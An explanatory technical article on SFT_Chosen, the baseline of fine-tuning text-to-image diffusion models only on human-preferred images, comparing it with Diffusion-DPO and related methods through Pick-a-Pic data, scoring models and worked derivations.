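# Fine-tuning text-to-image models on preferred images only: the SFT_Chosen baseline and its limits

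## What SFT_Chosen is and what it is compared with

SFT_Chosen, short for supervised fine-tuning on chosen images, is a way to fine-tune a text-to-image model on human preferences. People compare two images made from the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and the model then trains only on the picked images. Researchers mostly use it as a simple baseline for judging more elaborate methods, most of which also use the rejected images.

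Researchers disagree about whether those rejected images are worth using. Some think the preferred images are enough. Others think the training loss has to push the model away from the rejected ones. Still others keep the ordinary training and use the rejected images elsewhere, for instance when the model generates an image.

### How a diffusion model learns

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to clean up noisy ones. Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and its prompt $c$. The training program picks a random time step $t$ between 0 and $T$ (usually 1,000), draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

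$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

A fixed schedule sets $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$, so that a small $t$ leaves the image almost intact and a large $t$ buries it. (Stable Diffusion does this to a compressed version of the image, not to the pixels.) The network receives the noisy image, the prompt and the time step, and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta$ at the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over noise draws and time steps:

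$$L(c, x_0; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes the predicted noise away a little at a time.

Papers on alignment treat a low denoising loss on an image as a sign that the model is likely to produce that image. They use this stand-in because computing the probability directly would mean adding up every denoising path that ends in the image, which nobody can do. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) states the usual upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, a weighted sum of the denoising errors, so smaller errors lower the bound. Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences* explains in plain language that the better a model cleans up a noisy copy of an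 image, the more likely the clean image is under that model.

The training loss is an imperfect substitute for likelihood for two reasons. The weighted sum of denoising errors is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so the two need not fall by the same amount. In practice, trainers also drop the weights from the sum. A lower loss is therefore good evidence of a higher likelihood, but it doesn't measure the likelihood directly.

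One more piece of machinery comes in at sampling time. Under classifier-free guidance the model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler extrapolates from the second towards the first:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $w = 1$, this is the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) describe the result as approximately sampling from $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where the fit between image and prompt is weighted by $w$. Typical values are well above 1. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on iterative self-training, uses 5 for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

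### Preference pairs and where they come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winner $x^w$ and a loser $x^l$. Most work on SFT_Chosen and competing methods takes its pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a public web app. A user typed a prompt, got two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The users came through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and were unpaid; they used the app because they wanted images. By the time of the paper, the app had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users.

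Most later papers train on the second release, Pick-a-Pic v2. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) dropped the roughly 12% of pairs that ended in a tie and kept 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. *FestDPO* (2026) reports the same figures. That is about 14 pairs per prompt, which *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) regroups into one list of images per prompt.

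The app kept the preferred image on the screen for the next comparison, so an image that won five rounds is the winner in five pairs. If it lost the sixth round, it is also the loser in another pair. Training on winners therefore weights each image by how many rounds it won, unless someone removes the duplicates. It also includes images that the same user later rejected for one they preferred.

The images came from several generators. Kirstain and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (itself a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of SDXL, while Wallace and colleagues name only Dreamlike and a beta version of SDXL for v2. The app also varied the guidance scale $w$. Both the generator and the scale affected which image won. Users usually preferred Dreamlike to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and among the SDXL images a scale of 9 usually beat a scale of 3. So a winner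 can differ from its loser because it came from a different model or guidance scale, as well as through random variation in sampling.

How much does a win say about an image? The standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It supposes that each image has a hidden reward $r(x, c)$, and that the chance of a win depends on the difference:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

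Two images with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better image a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the gap, not on how high the rewards are, so the preferred image may be a poor one that was compared with a worse one.

The labels are noisy as well. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to guess the original users' choices, the guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (the measure gives half credit for some ties). Saeidi, Luo et al. (2025) found in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* that scores for how well images match their prompts overlap heavily between winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic v2.

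### The definition, and the names

SFT_Chosen takes the prompts of a preference dataset, pairs each with its winner, and continues training the base model with the denoising loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT-Chosen}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x^w,\,x^l) \sim D,\ \epsilon,\ t}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x^w + \sigma_t \epsilon,\ c,\ t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

The loser $x^l$ is in the dataset $D$ but does not appear inside the brackets. The loss also has no reference model, a frozen copy of the base model against which to measure change. Training starts at the base model's weights, and after that only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the model drifts. The loss doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so an image that won narrowly counts the same as one that won by a wide margin. SFT_Chosen also takes less compute, since it needs one noise prediction per example,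 while Diffusion-DPO, the preference objective of Wallace and colleagues, needs four per pair (winner and loser, each under the trained model and the frozen one).

SFT_Chosen is easy to confuse with two similar methods. Rejection fine-tuning also trains only on good images, but it uses new images generated by the current model, whereas SFT_Chosen takes them from a fixed dataset. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) describes a method that keeps only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic but contrasts their prompts with altered ones, so it still uses negative examples, unlike SFT_Chosen.

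The label comes from the 2024 paper by Hong and colleagues, who wrote "chosen-only supervised fine-tuning" and set "Chosen" as a subscript. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) published the conference version under the same title at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The paper's method, MaPO, adds a second term, for the margin between winner and loser, to the denoising loss on winners. Setting that term's weight to zero leaves exactly SFT_Chosen, so it is the natural baseline for MaPO.

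The practice is older than the label, and papers still use different names for it. Saeidi and colleagues also write SFT_Chosen, while Jiang and colleagues call the same baseline SFT-Pref. Another variant is SFT+, and many papers, including *InPO* (2025) and *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), simply write SFT. Using SFT alone can mislead, because in other papers it means training on hand-picked beautiful photographs that were never part of any comparison.

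### What the baseline is for

If a team trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 with a preference objective and people like the new images better, the improvement could have two sources. The model has seen several hundred thousand images that people liked, many of them from newer generators, and it has also learned from comparisons between winners and losers. Training on the liked images alone could explain the whole improvement. Jiang and colleagues remark that the images in their preference datasets are generally better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes, so this is a real concern for that base model.

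SFT_Chosen trains on the preferred images but doesn't use their comparisons with the rejected ones. If it does worse than the preference objective, the gap estimates how much those comparisons helped. If there is no gap, the comparisons added nothing that the judges could detect.

Comparing SFT_Chosen with Diffusion-DPO gives an imperfect estimate of the loser term's effect. Diffusion-DPO also adds a reference model, which keeps the trained model near its starting point, so a gap between the two methods could come from either difference. MaPO has no reference model, so comparing it with SFT_Chosen avoids this problem. The learning rate can also distort the comparison. Wallace and colleagues scale theirs inversely with $\beta$, the constant that sets how strongly the reference model constrains training, because the size of the gradient grows with $\beta$. SFT_Chosen has no $\beta$, so a learning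 rate that suits one loss may not suit the other, and a team that copies its settings across may be testing the baseline at a bad setting.

### What varies from paper to paper

Two papers that report "SFT" may have trained quite different models. The base model may be Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or SDXL. The training data also vary. *InPO* leaves out the 12% of pairs without a clear preference, as Wallace and colleagues did, while Hong and colleagues refer to a million pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the smaller first release of Pick-a-Pic. Hong and colleagues also ran SFT_Chosen on sets of only 1,000 pairs, which they built to teach a style or to discourage sexual images.

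The length of training also differs. Hong and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, or about four passes over a million pairs. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on preferred images only, as one component of their method, for 500 steps at the same batch size, or little more than one pass.

Learning rates are hard to compare. Wallace and colleagues report a rate of $2.048 \cdot 10^{-8}$ for Diffusion-DPO at $\beta = 2000$. Jiang and colleagues give the effective rate of that work as $2.048 \cdot 10^{-5}$, a thousand times higher, and their own as $9.6 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Training setups can also differ in which weights are trained. Hong and colleagues, and Saeidi and colleagues, fine-tuned the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. Low-rank training takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original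 weights and learns a small correction to them, but it leaves the model less room to change.

### The scoring models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most comparisons rely on scoring models, which are programs that rate images in place of people. Papers report either the average score or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one model's image scores higher than another's. Jiang and colleagues prefer the win rate because they consider it more robust. The right-hand column of the table shows how accurately each scorer predicted users' choices on the Pick-a-Pic test set, as measured by Kirstain and colleagues. Random guessing gets 56.8% on this test set.

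| Measure | What it rates | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | How much a Pick-a-Pic user would like the image, given the prompt | 70.5% |
| HPS v2 | Human preference given the prompt, learned from about 798,000 choices | 66.7% (the earlier HPS) |
| ImageReward | Human preference given the prompt, learned from detailed ratings and comparisons | 61.1% |
| CLIP score | How closely the image matches the text of the prompt | 60.8% |
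| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal of the image, ignoring the prompt | 56.8% |
| GenEval | Whether the right objects appear, in the right number, colour and position | not tested |

The aesthetic score predicted these users' choices no better than chance, so a reported gain on it may not mean that they would prefer the images. Unlike the other metrics, GenEval measures whether an image's contents match the prompt, not whether people would like the image.

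PickScore tops the column partly because it was trained on similar data to the model it scores. Kirstain and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on Pick-a-Pic, so it learned from the same app and much the same users as any model trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. Wallace and colleagues also used PickScore to track their checkpoints during training. Kirstain and colleagues note that PickScore sometimes gives the prettier image a higher score than the one that follows the prompt.

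This helps both SFT_Chosen and the preference objectives, but perhaps not equally. PickScore and Diffusion-DPO both use training losses based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares the two images in a pair, while SFT_Chosen makes no comparison. A preference method's lead over SFT_Chosen on PickScore alone could therefore come partly from this shared formula. The lead is stronger evidence when human raters, or a scorer trained on different data, agree.

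## The case for training on winners alone

The most practical argument for SFT_Chosen is that a team can run it with the code that trained the base model. The team swaps in new images and prompts, lowers the learning rate and continues training.

SFT_Chosen uses no reference model, so it needs only one copy of the network in memory. Dropping the reference model also saves time. Hong and colleagues report that MaPO, which has no reference model either, trained in 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO, and SFT_Chosen also skips the losing images. The memory saving matters less under low-rank training, where switching off the learned correction gives back the original model without a second copy. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, reports low-rank training with Diffusion-DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

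SFT_Chosen has no setting for how hard to push winners and losers apart. The team still has to choose a learning rate and decide when to stop training, as with any method.

Training on winners alone is also less likely to go badly wrong. Its squared error can't fall below zero, and the model can lower it only by predicting the noise on good images more accurately. A preference objective also falls when the model gets worse at predicting the noise on losers, and that error has no upper limit. In Baidu's image model, plain DPO inflated the error on rejected images until the model's internal representations collapsed, according to the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026). To counter this, the team added the ordinary loss back, with a weight of 0.35 on winners and 0.15 on losers. Jiang and colleagues saw Diffusion-DPO overfit even in a toy experiment with points on a plane.

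Finally, SFT_Chosen doesn't need pairs, and many records of what people like contain no rejected image. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the image service Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. SFT_Chosen can use them as they are, while Diffusion-DPO would need someone to find the other three.

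### What the model converges to

With unlimited data, training a model only on winners makes bad images rarer, even though none of the training images are labelled as bad. A short calculation gives the size of the reduction.

Suppose both images in a pair come independently from the same distribution $p(x)$ for a given prompt. Let $W(x)$ be the chance that image $x$ beats another random draw from $p$. There are two ways for $x$ to end up as the winner: it comes first and beats the second image, or it comes second and beats the first. Each has probability $p(x)\,W(x)$, so winners follow the distribution

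$$p_w(x) = 2\,p(x)\,W(x)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $W(x)$ is the average of $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$ over draws $y$ from $p$. The formula above is the $K = 2$ case of a result that Ferbach and colleagues derive for a person who picks one image out of $K$.

A model trained on unlimited winners converges to $p_w$, the winners' distribution, if its network is flexible enough to represent it. The denoising loss is lowest when the network predicts the average noise consistent with each noisy winner, and a sampler that follows those predictions in small steps, without guidance, reproduces $p_w$. A short training run moves the base model only part of the way to $p_w$.

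Each image's probability is multiplied by $2W(x)$. An image that beats half of its rivals stays as likely as before, one that beats 90% becomes 1.8 times as likely, and one that beats 5% becomes a tenth as likely. Since $W(x)$ can't exceed 1, no image can become more than twice as likely, but an image's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Images that are scarce among the winners become less likely even though the loss includes no losers, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the other images take a larger share.

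In an invented example, the base model makes a bad image 40% of the time, and a good image always beats a bad one. A winner is bad only if both images in the pair were bad, which happens in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of pairs. After training on winners, the model makes a bad image 16% of the time instead of 40%.

Real labels contain mistakes. Mixed pairs, with one good and one bad image, make up 48% of the total. If people choose the good image in 90% of those, the other 10% add 4.8 percentage points of bad winners, and the rate falls to 20.8% instead of 16%. With 70% accuracy it falls only to 30.4%, and with coin flips it stays at 40%. In general, with a bad-image rate $b$ and labels that are right a fraction $a$ of the time on mixed pairs, the new rate is

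$$b^2 + 2b(1-b)(1-a)$$

When a fault is rare, both images in a pair seldom have it, so most winners with the fault are labeling errors. A fault that appears in 5% of all images would appear in 0.25% of winners if the labels were perfect, but in 1.2% if they were 90% accurate.

This calculation also suggests that the losers are redundant. Half of all images win and half lose, so the losers' distribution must be $2p(x) - p_w(x)$. If the base model already represents $p$, the winners' distribution therefore determines the losers' distribution. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of $p_w(x)$ to $p(x)$ also ranks every image by its hidden reward. But this argument assumes unlimited data, and with a limited number of noisy comparisons, the losers could still help a model learn the same ranking faster.

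### A gentle filter

Ferbach and colleagues treat the factor-of-two limit as an advantage. They describe small values of $K$ as a form of regularisation, meaning that the limit keeps the model from concentrating all its probability on a few high-reward images. They also prove that a single round of picking raises the average of $e^{r(x)}$, provided rewards have an upper bound. The guaranteed gain grows with the variance of $e^{r(x)}$, so it is larger when the images differ more in quality.

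A team that wants a bigger change can let people choose from more images. If a Midjourney user always picked a good image when one was available, a bad winner would require four bad images, and the rate in the example would fall from 40% to 2.6%. As $K$ grows, the winners approach the distribution

$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[e^{r(y)}\right]}$$

Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same optimum when its penalty has a weight of 1. RLHF trains a model to earn high scores from a learned reward, and the penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. In the example with 90% accurate labels, the optimum has 6.9% bad images, compared with 20.8% for winners of pairs. So training on winners of pairs moves the model in the same direction, but less far.

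A team could also repeat the process on the new model's images, but Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained only on its own picked images eventually loses all variety in reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that mixing in enough reference data prevents a similar loss of variety when users' tastes also shift.

The calculation assumes that the pairs come from the model being trained, which isn't true of Pick-a-Pic. Its images came from several generators, and training on the winners moves a model towards the better images in that pool. This helps a weak base model. If 40% of the model's images are bad and it trains on winners from a pool where 20% are bad, its rate would fall to 4% with perfect labels. But a strong base model can get worse. If 10% of its images are bad and it trains on winners from a pool where 40% are bad, its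 rate would rise to 16%, even with perfect labels. This may help explain why SDXL's scores have fallen after such training.

Pick-a-Pic also filters more strongly than the formula implies, because some winners beat several rivals in a row. With perfect labels and a pool in which 40% of images are bad, only 6.4% of the images that won two rounds in a row would be bad.

### Evidence from hand-picked images

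The best-known evidence that good images alone can improve a model comes from Meta's *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a model on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 images, a step they called quality-tuning. They suspected that the pretrained model could already make beautiful images, but not reliably, and that a small set of examples would be enough to make it reliable.

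Most of the work went into choosing the 2,000 images. Automatic filters cut a pool of billions to 200,000, using signals such as the number of likes. Trained annotators then removed the mediocre images, leaving 20,000. Specialists in photography kept the best 2,000, judging composition, lighting, colour and background. They also considered whether each image was among the best photos they had ever seen of its subject. The team wrote new captions for the chosen images.

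People compared images from the tuned and pretrained models on PartiPrompts, a public benchmark, and on a set of prompts based on what real users ask for. They preferred the looks of the tuned model's images by 82.9% to 15.4% on PartiPrompts and 91.2% to 7.9% on the user prompts, and the rest were ties. The tuned model also followed prompts better, winning 36.7% to 21.0% on PartiPrompts. Dai and colleagues suggest that the new captions caused this second improvement, because pretraining captions are noisy; if so, choosing good images doesn't explain the whole gain.

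Even very small training sets improved the model. Before tuning, people preferred its images to SDXL's in 24.8% of comparisons. Tuning on 100 images raised that to 60.3%, on 1,000 to 63.2% and on 2,000 to 67.0%, so the first 100 images accounted for most of the improvement.

Dai and colleagues stopped training after at most 15,000 steps, although the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few images made the model overfit and lose some of its range. At their batch size of 64, 15,000 steps is 480 passes over the 2,000 images. They also note that quality-tuning may not fix gaps from pretraining, such as objects the model never learned to draw properly.

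### The supervised stage in current image models

Similar stages are now common in training large image models. Many of these models predict a velocity (the direction from noise to image or back) instead of the noise, but their supervised loss is still a squared error on good images.

The supervised stage is usually short. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Alibaba, lists 950,000 steps of pretraining in two phases, followed by about 10,000 supervised steps, or about 1% of the total, on strictly filtered and manually selected images. *Wan-Image* (2026) reports 13,000 supervised steps. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports 10,000, on images that passed a vision-language model's check for defects and then a human review.

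Teams use the fine-tuning stage to improve how images look and to fix particular weaknesses. For the first Qwen-Image, annotators chose clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic images (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Baidu collected separate sets for posters, game screenshots, portraits and other popular uses. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes using a few thousand annotated examples to improve text rendering and views of a subject from several angles. Before that stage, its team narrowed the training data to good images, and credits that step with suppressing artefacts. This supports the main argument for training on winners alone, which is that a model can make fewer bad images without being trained against any.

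However, *Seedream 2.0* (2025), on ByteDance's model, reports that training on highly artistic images made the output more beautiful but less faithful to the prompts, so the team had to resample its data to preserve prompt following. Emu showed no such loss, perhaps because of its new captions. Seedream's supervised stage also used more than positive examples. It included generated images labelled "negative samples" to help the model tell real images from fake ones.

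Almost none of these teams stop at the supervised stage. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) both place reinforcement learning or RLHF after it. Others continue with DPO, which also trains on the losing images. In the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's team used DPO to reduce distorted shapes and visible artefacts, then added three further methods. For *NextStep-1* (2025), the supervised model generated 16 candidate images per prompt for DPO. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes pairing a curated image with one from the supervised model and using scoring models to pick the winner.

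The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives scores from before and after the training stages that followed supervised fine-tuning. Annotators picked the best and worst of several generated images for DPO. The team then used GRPO, a method that generates a group of images for one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The model scored 0.87 on GenEval before these two stages and 0.91 after them. The largest gain was in placing objects correctly, from 0.76 to 0.87. For the second version, the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) reports a gain of 78 Elo points in an arena where people compare images from different models. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 61% of direct comparisons with the earlier version.

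These gains show that a curated supervised stage leaves room for improvement, but not that training on losers was responsible, because the later stages also added fresh images from the model itself, new reward models and more training. Neither Qwen report tests what the same effort would have achieved with winners alone. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes preference training as a way past the "ceiling of supervised imitation". It also reports a broad consensus that this ceiling depends on the quality of the training data, which suggests that better images could raise it.

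### Curated images and crowd winners

This evidence may only partly carry over to SFT_Chosen, which uses the same loss but very different images. Emu's annotators kept one image in 100 from the pool they looked at, after automatic filters had already removed nearly everything else. A Pick-a-Pic winner only had to be preferred to one other image. Keeping one image in 100 can increase the best images' share of the pool up to 100 times, while picking one of two can at most double it.

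Emu's specialists also judged whether each image was good, and they could reject a whole batch. Pick-a-Pic's users chose between two images, so one with mangled hands could still become a training example if the other was just as bad. When Qwen-Image's annotators compared images for DPO, they could avoid this problem by marking every candidate for a prompt as unsatisfactory.

Emu's success is therefore good evidence that the supervised fine-tuning loss can improve a model a great deal without any rejected images. It is weaker evidence that several hundred thousand crowd-chosen winners would have the same effect, and Dai and colleagues warn against putting quantity before quality.

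A team could try to close the gap by keeping only the best winners. Wallace and colleagues used 851,293 pairs, and keeping one winner in 100 would leave about 8,500 images before removing duplicates, roughly four times the size of Emu's set. But a click records only that someone preferred one image to another, so the team would need people or a scoring model to choose among the winners.

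## The case for training against the losing image

Training on winners alone has an effect of fixed strength. In the example where 40% of a model's images are bad and people's labels are right 90% of the time, 20.8% of the winning images are still bad, and no setting in SFT_Chosen lowers that share. Including the losing image in the loss allows a stronger effect that a team can adjust.

Most attempts to do this build on Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues adapted from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models.

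### Reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, a high average reward for the model $p_\theta$ with a penalty for moving away from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x, c)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own images. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of that separation. Without the penalty, the best a model could do is produce the highest-reward image for each prompt every time. With the penalty, the optimum is

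$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(x, c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this formula for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the divergence from $p^*$ is zero.

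In the running example, labels are right 90% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, between good and bad images. The optimum then multiplies the base model's odds of a good image, which are 60 to 40, by $9^{1/\beta}$.

| Target | Factor on the odds of a good image | Bad images |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 40% |
| Winners of pairs | 2.5 | 20.8% |
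| Optimum at $\beta = 2$ | 3 | 18.2% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 9 | 6.9% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 81 | 0.8% |

In this example, training on winners has the same target as a penalty of about 2.4, and lowering $\beta$ further moves the target much closer to the preferred images. The percentages are theoretical optima rather than training results, and they assume a model that can represent any distribution and a loss that recovers the true reward.

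A low $\beta$ also magnifies weak preferences. If people pick the brighter of two images 60% of the time, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of a bright image by 1.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by 58, so a slight human preference for brightness becomes a strong bias in the model.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, because it solves the formula for the reward:

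$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, which sums over every possible image. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both images in a pair have the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. DPO puts the trained model in place of $p^*$ and drops the $Z(c)$ term, which leaves the implicit reward:

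$$\hat r_\theta(x) = \beta\,\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big]$$

It is positive for an image that the trained model is more likely to make than the reference model is. Training then looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x^w) - \hat r_\theta(x^l)\big)\right]$$

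A diffusion model can't compute $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ directly, so Diffusion-DPO works with denoising steps instead. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, it replaces the penalty on final images with a penalty on whole denoising paths, which is an upper bound on the original. The loss then has an average over paths inside $-\log\sigma$. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average to move outside, which gives another upper bound and lets the model train on one random time step at a time. Sampling the paths that lead to a given image would still be impractical, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the image in the ordinary way and uses the noisy copy, as Saeidi and colleagues explain.

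What remains is a comparison of denoising errors. Write $E_\theta(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$ for the trained model's error on a noisy copy of $x$, $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's error on the same copy, and $d(x) = E_\theta(x) - E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the difference. The loss is

$$L_{\text{Diff-DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\,d(x^w) - d(x^l)\,]\big)\right], \qquad \kappa = \beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)$$

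Here $T$ is the number of time steps and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight for the noise level, usually a constant. A negative $d(x)$ means the trained model removes noise from the image better than the reference model. The loss falls when the trained model's denoising, relative to the reference model, improves more on the winner than on the loser.

Papers often fold $T$ and $\omega$ into $\beta$. The *Divergence Minimization* paper does so in its runs, where $\beta$ ranges from 100 to 6,000. The example's $\beta = 1$ is therefore on a different scale. Because of the two bounds and the substituted noise, the minimum of this loss need not be exactly $p^*$.

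### The gradient, and how to get back to SFT_Chosen

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{Diff-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\kappa\,\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,d(x^w) - d(x^l)\,]\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^w) - \nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^l)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the winner's error down and the loser's error up. The factor in front sets the weight of each pair. At the start, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both values of $d$ are zero and every pair has a weight of $\kappa/2$. The weight shrinks towards zero as the winner pulls ahead and grows towards $\kappa$ if the loser does. With $\kappa = 2000$, a lead of just 0.001 for the winner cuts the logistic factor from 0.5 to 0.12.

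Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion-SDPO* that this factor scales the two gradients equally and so doesn't change the direction of the update. That is true for a single pair, but over a batch the direction does change, because pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight.

The reference model is missing from the last bracket because its weights are frozen, so its errors have no gradient. Apart from supplying the starting weights, it influences training only through the adaptive weight. Replacing that weight with 1 therefore removes the reference model as well and leaves

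$$\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^w) - \nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^l)$$

Dividing the DPO gradient for a pair by its adaptive weight and then deleting the loser's term leaves $\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x^w)$. Its average over pairs, noise draws and time steps is the gradient of SFT_Chosen. Jiang and colleagues take the first step for a version of DPO with separate models for winners and losers, which gives each model an ordinary denoising loss.

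The order of removal matters in practice. If the adaptive weight is removed first, while the losing image is still in the loss, the push against losing images no longer weakens as the gap widens.

### What the losers could add

The earlier argument that losing images are redundant holds only if the pairs come from the model being trained. If they come from elsewhere, SFT_Chosen's target depends on the quality of that pool, while DPO's ideal optimum depends on the reference model and the reward, as long as the pairs cover every kind of image the reference model makes.

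The strong base model in the earlier example produces 10% bad images, and 40% of the images in the training pool are bad. If labels are right 90% of the time, SFT_Chosen would raise the model's rate of bad images to 20.8%, while DPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ would cut it to 1.2%.

The advantage reverses for a weak base model. If 60% of its images are bad and 20% of the pool's are, only 7.2% of the winners are bad, while DPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ produces bad images 14.3% of the time. This is because a preference objective improves on what the reference model already makes, while SFT_Chosen can learn from a better generator's images. On this reasoning, SFT_Chosen should do best with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and worst with newer base models.

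Training against the losing image may also make learning more efficient. The two images in a pair share a prompt and often much of their content. If both pictures of a lighthouse have a purple sky, SFT_Chosen trains the model towards purple skies as well as whatever made the winner better. Subtracting the loser's gradient largely cancels the sky's contribution, so more of the update comes from the difference that people responded to. This works less well when the images come from different generators, as they can in Pick-a-Pic, because the generators differ in many ways that may not have affected the user's choice.

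These advantages depend on the model learning something close to the true reward, which is hard with finite data. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, however large the gap becomes. The gap settles at a value like $\ln 9$ only if the network treats similar pairs alike, so that the 10% of contrary labels keep the other 90% from widening it further. If the network memorises individual pairs, nothing limits the gap. Hong and colleagues make a related criticism in the 2026 version of their paper, arguing that DPO's implicit reward overfits easily because it has no upper or lower bound.

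The network's capacity also matters. The *Divergence Minimization* paper proves that, with many samples drawn from the reference model, training with Diffusion-DPO amounts to minimising a forward KL divergence from a version of the optimal distribution. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing any region where this target has probability, so a network too small to match the target tends to spread probability over all those regions and the gaps between them. The paper proposes reversing the divergence, which penalises images in regions where the target has little probability. This changes how a limited network behaves but leaves the ideal solution the same.

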